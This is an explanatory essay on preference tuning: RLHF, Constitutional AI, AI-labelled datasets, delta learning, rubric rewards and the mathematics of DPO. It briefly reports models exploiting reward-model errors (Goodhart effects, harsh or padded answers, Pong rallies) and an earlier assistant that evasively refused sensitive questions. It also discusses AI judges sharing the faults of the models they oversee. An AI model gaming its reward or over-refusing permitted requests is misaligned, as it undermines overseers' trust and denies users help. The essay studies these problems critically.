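# How cost and convenience shaped preference tuning: AI feedback, direct preference optimization and synthetic labels

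## How preference tuning works and what human grounding means

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers so that it gives more of the preferred kind. It comes late in development, after the developer has pretrained the model to predict the next word over a very large body of text and begun turning it into an assistant that answers questions. In the original form of preference tuning, people read several answers to one prompt and mark which are better. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in 2022 and says it used the same method for ChatGPT, with slightly different data collection.

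That form relies on human judgments, which cost money, and on a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses them to improve the model but is hard to run. Many developers have since replaced one or the other. With AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of a person. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, keeps the comparisons but drops the reinforcement learning. Both changes matter for AI safety because safety researchers had promoted human comparisons as a way to get people's real aims into a machine. Cheaper training might have weakened the link between those aims and the model, left it unchanged, or strengthened it if the savings went into better data. To tell which, we need to know what the original method did and exactly where people were involved.

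### Why train on comparisons?

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. A tuned version of the same model named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

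Developers have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. This works up to a point, but people can often recognize a good result that they could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do backflips. A backflip is difficult to demonstrate through a body so unlike a human one, and it is not clear what formula would reward it. So they watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip. After 900 such choices, made in under an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

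Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing options than when giving them marks out of ten, although consistent marks would carry more information. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores even when a program supplied perfect scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

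Comparisons also help with language models because imitation trains the model word by word, and only on examples of what to write. A comparison covers the whole answer and includes a worse one for the model to steer away from.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons usable at scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, is the standard account.

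The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model to answer prompts and gives the later steps a reasonable starting point.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's own models. Ouyang and colleagues chose this format to speed up collection, since ranking four answers yields six preference pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

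The third step fits a reward model to these pairs. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. No contractor ever supplied such a number. The training infers it from the choices, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

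$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a gap in points corresponding to a chance of winning.

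Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so training changes the scores more when the judge picks the answer to which the model gave the lower probability.

The formula is a convenient simplification of how people choose. It implies that judges almost never err when one answer is far better, which is false, and Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random a tenth of the time. A deeper problem is that each answer gets a single score, which combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that the classical theorem justifying a single scale of value requires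 stable and consistent preferences. Real preferences drift and depend on framing, and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Still, the scores carry information about the labelers. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Any two of OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

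In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

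averaged over the prompts. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of the answers that the model now writes. The second is a penalty for drift. It takes each answer, asks how much more likely that answer has become than it was for the frozen copy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

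Two invented answers show what $\beta$ does. The first scores 3.0 and has become about 22,000 times as likely as before, a log ratio of 10. The second scores 2.5 and has a log ratio of 2. The net value is the score minus $\beta$ times the log ratio. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the net values are 2.0 and 2.3, so the second answer ranks higher. If $\beta$ is 0.02, they are 2.8 and 2.46, and the first answer ranks higher even though it has drifted further from the starting model. The developer wants some drift, since without it the model would not change at all. But the reward model was trained on answers that resemble the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as new answers move further from those.

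### What makes PPO awkward

PPO uses four models: the actor, which is the model being trained, the frozen reference copy, the reward model, and a critic that predicts the score. PPO makes words more likely when they do better than the critic predicted, but limits how much one update can change their probabilities. *ReaL* (2024) counts six operations in every round: the actor writes, the other three models each evaluate what it wrote, and then the actor and the critic each train.

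PPO's four models all have to fit in memory. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that PPO needs more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. For a model with seven billion parameters, small even then, they estimated about 220 gigabytes, on hardware with 80 gigabytes per chip. They did not run full PPO themselves because of the expense. If the developer freezes most of the network and trains small add-on modules, one base model can serve as all four models, and Santacroce and colleagues reduced the total to around 70 gigabytes this way. Four full-sized models are therefore standard but not necessary, though the workarounds require more engineering.

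Sampling also takes time. Supervised fine-tuning reads a fixed file of answers, but PPO needs new answers from the current model, which writes them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that writing answers took over 68% of the running time. Most of the hardware sits idle while a few long answers finish, and *OPPO* (2025) measured processor use below 40% during this phase. In the *OPPO* experiments, letting training fall a few rounds behind sampling to reduce the waiting slowed learning and produced a worse model. The share of time spent on sampling depends heavily on the set-up, however. In a PPO run timed for *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a step took 582 seconds, including 181 for writing answers, 160 for updating the actor and 151 for updating the critic.

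RLHF still took little computation compared with pretraining. The PPO stage of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for training GPT-3, so a laboratory that could train GPT-3 could easily run PPO as well. RLHF was harder for groups that started from someone else's pretrained model and had only a few chips and no team to keep four models running together.

PPO is also unreliable, and Santacroce and colleagues call its results highly inconsistent across implementations. On questions from the StackExchange websites, their standard PPO models learned to repeat themselves, and several attempts to fix this failed. In GPT-4's evaluation, the standard PPO model did slightly worse than the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that training a reward model of GPT-3's full size could be unstable, so it used one with six billion parameters, which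 was also much cheaper.

The most serious difficulty is that optimization exploits the reward model's mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of summarizers under increasing pressure to score highly and asked people to judge the summaries. Light pressure improved the summaries. With more pressure, people rated them lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. That study used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges to track true quality cheaply. Quality rose roughly with the square root of the drift from the starting model and then declined. The penalty in the objective is meant to prevent this decline, but it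 only limits the damage.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall outside PPO, in direct methods that have no separate reward model. Training hard on a limited set of judgments carries this risk with any method.

### Why safety researchers wanted human comparisons, and what they doubted

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, were concerned with a safety problem. For a robot to learn to clean a table, someone has to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensors. That definition will be rough, and a capable machine may satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted. If people could instead convey what they wanted by judging the robot's behavior, no one would have to get the definition right in advance.

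They also cared about cost from the start. A learning system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score in full. Instead, people judged a small sample, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest. On the Atari games, this reduced the human labor for a run to about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The first large saving in human judgment was therefore part of RLHF itself, since even in the purest form of RLHF, most scores come from a model's predictions of human preferences.

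In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They argued that the low cost of tuning mattered for safety, because developers would have a reason to skip it if it were expensive or damaged the model's abilities.

The same researchers doubted that people could judge everything. Christiano and colleagues had already failed to teach a machine the first level of the game Q*bert with human labels, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing to watch. The problem is worse with language. OpenAI sensibly told its labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but this means that human judgment is scarcest for the answers that are hardest to check. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their work did not address the problems specific to systems more capable than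 people, but they saw RLHF as a building block for proposals that might. One of these was recursive reward modelling, from 2018, in which AI assistants trained with human feedback help people judge harder work. So there was a safety argument for using AI in judging before AI labels became the cheap option. But that argument was for helping human judges, and it doesn't by itself justify removing them to save money.

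### Four parts of human grounding

Human grounding is the degree to which people set the standard, apply it to cases, supply the cases and check the result. A developer can keep people in some of these roles and drop them from others, so asking only whether a model was trained with "human feedback" is too imprecise. InstructGPT shows what each role involves.

OpenAI's researchers set the standard for labelers by writing the instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say the models were therefore aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the labelers'. The wording of the instructions matters a good deal. The researchers told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the finished model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.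 The researchers suspected that the instruction was the cause.

The contractors applied the standard to cases, which is what most people mean by "human feedback". Even here that feedback was limited, since most comparisons got a label from only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues say this was because of cost.

Customers typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's test interface and labelers wrote some, so the prompts reflected things people wanted from a model. Models wrote the answers being compared. This has always been normal in RLHF, so using machine-written answers is not in itself a break with the original method. The important questions are which model wrote the answers and whether they include the mistakes that the model in training tends to make.

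Human labelers also rated the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Without such a check, good instructions and careful labels are little evidence of how the finished model behaves. Lambert thinks this is the weak point of commercial practice, because companies publish accounts of how their models should behave, but outsiders can't trace the path from those documents through the training data to actual behavior.

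### Three choices that developers often bundle

Preference tuning involves three separate decisions: who labels the answers, where the answers come from and which algorithm does the training. Much of the argument about it groups these decisions into two packages, "human feedback with PPO" and "AI feedback with DPO", but the 2017 experiments already show that they can be made independently.

Christiano and colleagues first replaced the human contractors with a program that knew each clip's true score, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels did better because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

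In another test, they kept the same algorithm and the program as labeler, but took all the clips from the beginning of training instead of collecting new ones as the machine improved. The results were poor. In Pong, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The labels were perfectly accurate, but they described how the machine had behaved early in training, not how it behaved later.

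The reinforcement learning algorithm was replaceable too. The team used one for Atari and another for the robots, neither of them PPO, and turned comparisons into rewards the same way for both. Because the tasks differed, the results don't show which algorithm is better, but they do show that the choice of algorithm is independent of the labeler.

The same holds for language models. Santacroce and colleagues ran PPO on answers ranked by GPT-4 and on summaries compared by people. Training was steadiest on the GPT-4 data, but the prompts and answers also differed, so we can't attribute the steadier training to the labeler.

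These choices raise different concerns. Replacing PPO with DPO while keeping the same human labels doesn't change who judges the answers, but replacing the contractors with a language model does, even if PPO stays. Even excellent human labels can miss the faults of the model in training if they were collected on old answers from other models, as happened with the Pong labels. When a developer makes all three changes in one release, comparing the model before and after cannot show which one helped or hurt.

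## How AI labels and synthetic preference pairs are made, and the reasons their authors gave

In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described an assistant trained to handle harmful requests without any human labels for harmfulness. A language model judged harmfulness instead, following a short list of written principles that the researchers called a constitution. The method left the rest of RLHF almost unchanged, including the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Other developers have since found cheaper ways to produce preference pairs, including one in which neither a person nor a model compares the answers.

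### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic began with a model it had trained by ordinary RLHF on human judgments of helpfulness alone. Such a model tends to comply with any request, including requests for help with crimes. To elicit its worst answers, the researchers used 42,496 prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into saying something harmful. A pretrained model generated another 140,335 prompts after being shown some examples.

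In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers' script then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. The script next adds an instruction to rewrite the answer, and the model advises against the hack. The script repeats this four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers. They mixed in the original model's answers to 135,296 human-written requests for ordinary help to keep the new model useful.

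Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite. The critiques were often wrong or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second stage is RLHF with a model, rather than a person, comparing the answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no further training, reads the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers compute the label from the probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B as its reply, scaled to add up to 1, rather than from a written verdict. If A gets 0.42 and B gets 0.18, the label is a 70%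 preference for A.

These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, whereas training on a 100% label pushes the two scores apart without limit. The researchers ran into this problem when they had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, because after writing an argument for A, it gave A a probability close to 1. They capped those labels at 60%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. Without the cap, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

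The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. After the usual reinforcement learning, crowdworkers evaluated 24 versions of the models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. By their judgments, the new assistant was less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels, and it almost never avoided answering a question.

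When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, though, it became harsh with users or padded its answers with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Using AI labels did not prevent this overoptimization of the reward model, an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Which of Anthropic's motives were about cost?

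Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the method. They wanted to study how AI could help people supervise other AI systems, get rid of evasive answers, make the principles behind a model visible, and shorten each round of experiments. Only the last reason is plainly about efficiency, and they describe saving time rather than wages. Previously, they had to collect new human labels whenever they changed what the assistant should do, but with a constitution they could edit a sentence and rerun the labeling.

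Anthropic's previous assistant often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", and could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded this because Anthropic had asked them to pick the less harmful answer, and few answers are less harmful than a refusal. New human labels under better instructions might also have fixed the problem, but they would have taken longer to collect, so cost probably influenced the choice to use AI labels as well.

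This history also makes the results harder to interpret. The crowdworkers who compared the final models had new instructions to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when two answers were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human labels had learned from labels collected under the old instructions, which put it at a disadvantage unrelated to who did the labeling.

The case for transparency is strong for the standard itself, because anyone can read 16 sentences, whereas no one can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize the standard behind them. The case is weaker for how the model applies the standard. If the rewrite improves even though the critique is wrong, reading the critique doesn't explain the improvement.

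Bai and colleagues were interested in AI supervision for reasons of both cost and safety. They hoped to use less human supervision of higher quality, and they expected people to need AI help to oversee systems that outperform them. They described the experiment as a deliberately extreme test of how little human input would suffice, but their long-term aim was to make human supervision more effective rather than remove it.

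The researchers also warned that the added automation in their method could obscure how decisions get made, and that developers who need less human feedback can more easily release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed. That is a loss because reading what the model writes, which is part of what makes collecting labels slow, can turn up problems that nobody was looking for. But the method could also spare people the unpleasant work of baiting models into saying terrible things. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in an ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group of people should revise them.

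### UltraFeedback: many models answer and GPT-4 scores

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, were more direct about cost. Open-source developers had few preference datasets, and those were small or covered narrow tasks, because human labels take money, time and knowledge. The paper argued that AI labels would be cheaper and would improve as the judge models did. Reliability was an obstacle as well as price. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says the change to AI-made data came with models in GPT-4's class, because weaker ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data.

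Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they had four models write answers, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They mixed model families and sizes so that good answers would not always come in the same writing style.

GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of what each score meant and gave a reason for each score. It received all four answers at once so that its standard would not shift between them. To make a preference pair, a developer can average each answer's four scores and mark the answer with the higher average as chosen. An answer that averages 4.5 beats one that averages 3.5, but the pair does not record the one-point gap. The 255,864 answers yielded 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many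 as in the largest human-labeled dataset to which Cui and colleagues compared theirs.

They tested the scores by training a reward model on them and measuring how often it predicted human choices. Across four human-labeled datasets, it was right 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but three of the four test sets came from the same sources as the added comparisons. On the fourth, WebGPT, a set of answers to questions, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human labels seem to have helped mainly on the kinds of comparison they came from.

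Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 62.0% when the researchers replaced GPT-4's four separate scores with one overall score, which GPT-4 had given to each answer on its own. The four scores may have worked better because their criteria were finer or because GPT-4 had seen the answers side by side.

GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers. Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that language models tend to prefer their own writing. Like the old Pong clips, UltraFeedback's comparisons may not cover the mistakes a new model makes, because other models wrote the answers.

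### Pairs from rules that code can check

A program can check whether an answer follows some instructions. Lambert's example is a prompt to describe the ocean in all lowercase. The developer runs the prompt once with the lowercase instruction and once without it, and marks the lowercase answer as chosen. A line of code can confirm that it has no capital letters, so the label costs almost nothing. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined 23 checkable constraints into 48,000 different prompts, which they used to build preference pairs.

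The label is reliable only if someone runs the check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of more than 66,000 pairs of this kind. When the developers tested the chosen answers, only about 26,000 obeyed their constraints, so roughly 60% didn't meet the criterion for being marked as better. Yet adding the verified pairs raised the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, by only one point and slightly lowered its average on other benchmarks. The developers included unverified pairs in the final mix for their eight-billion-parameter model because that mix gave good results overall.

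The range of things code can check is also narrow. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted 8,887 checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts. Over 70% of them required an answer to contain or begin with certain words, or to have a certain number of paragraphs. Such checks don't test whether an answer is true, so if a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase, a false description in lowercase scores higher than a true one that contains capitals.

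*VerIF* (2025) deals with this by using code to check requirements such as length and a language model to check requirements such as style. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses a language model to write the checking code itself. A model also writes six test cases for each checker, which must score above 80% to be used, so a checker can fail one test and still pass.

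Human annotators can catch unclear pairs that filtering rules miss. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test set for AI judges, kept only pairs in which the chosen answer did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Annotators then read the pairs and removed ambiguous ones, such as those in which the rejected answer was better written, or in which both answers broke a constraint but the rejected one broke it less badly. This is practical for a test set, but for a training set built from 48,000 prompts, it would use up much of the saving that made the method attractive.

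### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used neither a judge nor a checker. They had a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer every prompt, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They claim that the difference in quality between the two answers, the "delta", can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model could already write.

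Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on something easy to count. A small Llama model normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two over three reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The model can surpass both examples because a preference pair indicates which direction to move but not how far.

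Geng and colleagues based their main experiment on the Tülu 3 recipe, in which large models wrote the answers and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting model but took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with three billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model half that size. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computation as in the original recipe, and the labels were free.

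The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the new pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The larger Qwen model itself scored 57.5, barely higher than the starting model. Even pairs from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised the average to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored 45.8.

Model size is a crude label, but GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. When the researchers relabeled the data with GPT-4o's choices, the average score was 62.9, no better than with size alone. However, the GPT-4o labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA, 62.4 compared with 57.7 for the size labels. That difference matters for safety because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

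Geng and colleagues also proved that the method works in a simplified setting. Suppose each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. With suitable settings, the student very probably improves if

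$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how far this movement reinforces the student's existing errors. If the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.6, the left side is 0.128. The student can then improve as long as $n$ is below about 0.21, even though it starts out well ahead of both teachers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so $n$ is usually close to zero.

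The condition can fail if the better teacher makes the student's kind of mistake more often than the worse teacher does. For example, if larger models were more accurate but also more flattering, always choosing their answers could make a flattering student more flattering. The procedure gives no one a chance to notice this, because no one looks at the pairs.

Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't always help either. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a student model on pairs of answers, one from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the other from the 32- or 14-billion version, and the student got worse. DPO had made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. The researchers suspect that both were much better than anything the student would write, so training pushed it away from good behavior.

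### Rubric rewards

A rubric brings the judge back but gives it a list of criteria for each prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit about ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and also asks for engaging language. An LLM judge checks an answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

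$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the two firm criteria weigh 1.0 each and the style criterion 0.3. A lively answer with five artifacts, two of them Egyptian, meets the first and last criteria, so it scores 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such scores directly in reinforcement learning, without preference pairs or a separate reward model. Their model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. They argued that reward models trained on comparisons pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. Human-written rubrics for medicine and science were scarce and expensive, so language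 models wrote seven to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer.

An experiment on medical questions suggests that a model can take over writing the grading criteria from humans without an obvious loss, provided it has a good answer to work from. The researchers scored the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on an AI judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it an AI-written rubric but no reference answer raised it to 32.0%. When the AI wrote its rubric from the reference answer, the score was 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% achieved with human-written rubrics.

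GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in the main tests, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that this judge rates highly. But rubric training also helped on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's preferences have little effect on the score. The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, instead of deciding on each criterion separately. A single rating is harder to inspect because it doesn't show how each criterion contributed.

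Rubrics are useful even where code can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that checking only whether the answer is right gives no information about the reasoning, and that a rubric can penalize a correct answer reached through bad steps.

### What remains for people

All five methods hand some of the judging to a machine, but they leave different work to people.

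| Method | Setting the standard | Applying it | Supplying the cases | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Researchers write the principles and sample judgments | People judge helpfulness, a model judges harm | Crowdworkers write some prompts, models write the rest and all the answers | Crowdworkers compare the finished models |
| UltraFeedback | Researchers write the scoring guide | GPT-4 | Researchers collect public prompts, 17 models answer | Existing human comparisons test the reward model |
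| Constraint pairs | Researchers choose the constraints | Code, sometimes with a model | Models write the answers and often the prompts | Mostly benchmarks that code can score |
| Delta learning | Researchers assume that larger is better | No one | Researchers reuse prompts, two small models answer | Benchmarks |
| Rubric rewards | Models write criteria, often from reference answers | An LLM judge | Researchers collect prompts, the model in training answers | An LLM judge with physicians' rubrics, and multiple-choice tests |

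Crowdworkers wrote only about 14% of the prompts in Constitutional AI's reinforcement learning stage, because Bai and colleagues added nearly a million model-written ones. The human share of the cases was therefore smaller than the label counts suggest. Constitutional AI is also the only method in the table whose main test was people comparing the finished models' outputs. Anthropic stopped using people for one kind of labeling but still paid them to make these comparisons, which is how it could tell that the new judge had worked.

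The other methods still involve human influence, but much of it is indirect. The makers of GPT-4 and the Qwen models had already trained them, and that training shapes the models' answers and judgments. A developer who uses those answers and judgments adopts standards that other people set, usually without being able to read the instructions those people wrote.

### Supervising stronger systems, or saving on labelers?

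Safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided. AI feedback is a natural candidate. Contractors at OpenAI skipped answers they lacked the expertise to assess, and a capable AI judge might be able to assess them. Bai and colleagues wrote that, for this to work, the AI supervisor's ability must keep pace with that of the system it supervises, and the supervisor must stay aligned with what people want.

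On 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is encouraging evidence of ability, but only for cases where people knew the right answer. Starting with those cases was sensible, because researchers need known answers to grade a judge. The results can't show that the judge remains reliable where people don't know the answer. They are also weak evidence of alignment, because even a capable judge will let through a flaw it shares with the model it supervises.

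The later methods look more like a way to save money. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's judgments to train weaker models, which doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available. Delta learning has no overseer. Geng and colleagues suggest that preference labels on human-level answers might one day train models that surpass people, but this is still a conjecture, because the models they trained had at most eight billion parameters and the benchmarks had known answers.

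Using AI labels to save money doesn't always mean losing human grounding. Anthropic had crowdworkers and replaced part of their work with AI feedback. A university group that could never have paid for 300,000 human comparisons gave up nothing by using GPT-4, since its realistic alternatives were a small human dataset or no preference tuning at all.

Collecting more labels from an AI judge doesn't correct its biases. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. If people independently make random mistakes on 30% of comparisons, a majority vote of 11 people is wrong only about 8% of the time. If an AI judge favors long answers, asking it 11 times mostly repeats the same mistake. A developer who wants oversight therefore has to spend some of the savings on people who check the judge, especially on answers where it might share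 the model's faults. The training data will look the same if a developer who only wants cheaper labels skips this step.

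## What the mathematics of direct preference optimization keeps and removes

Even with preference pairs labeled by people or a model, PPO still needs a reward model, a critic and a steady supply of new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can do without all three. The method keeps the RLHF objective, including the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but rearranges it so that the pairs train the language model directly.

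### The derivation in four steps

The first step solves the RLHF objective on paper. If the model could take any form at all, the best one for a prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best probability for an answer $y$ is the probability that the frozen reference copy gives it, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. The multiplier grows with the answer's score $r$, and it grows faster when $\beta$ is small, because a small $\beta$ penalizes drift from the reference less. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reference probability times the multiplier over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

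This model is the best because, for any model $\pi$, the objective equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the reference copy writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and $Z$ is 2.79. The best model writes the answers 18%, 29% and 53% of the time.

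Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could do little with it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

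An answer's score is therefore $\beta$ times the log ratio, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The log ratio measures how much more likely the answer is under the best model than under the reference model. Anyone with both models could work out the scores that led to the best model, apart from the amount that depends on the prompt.

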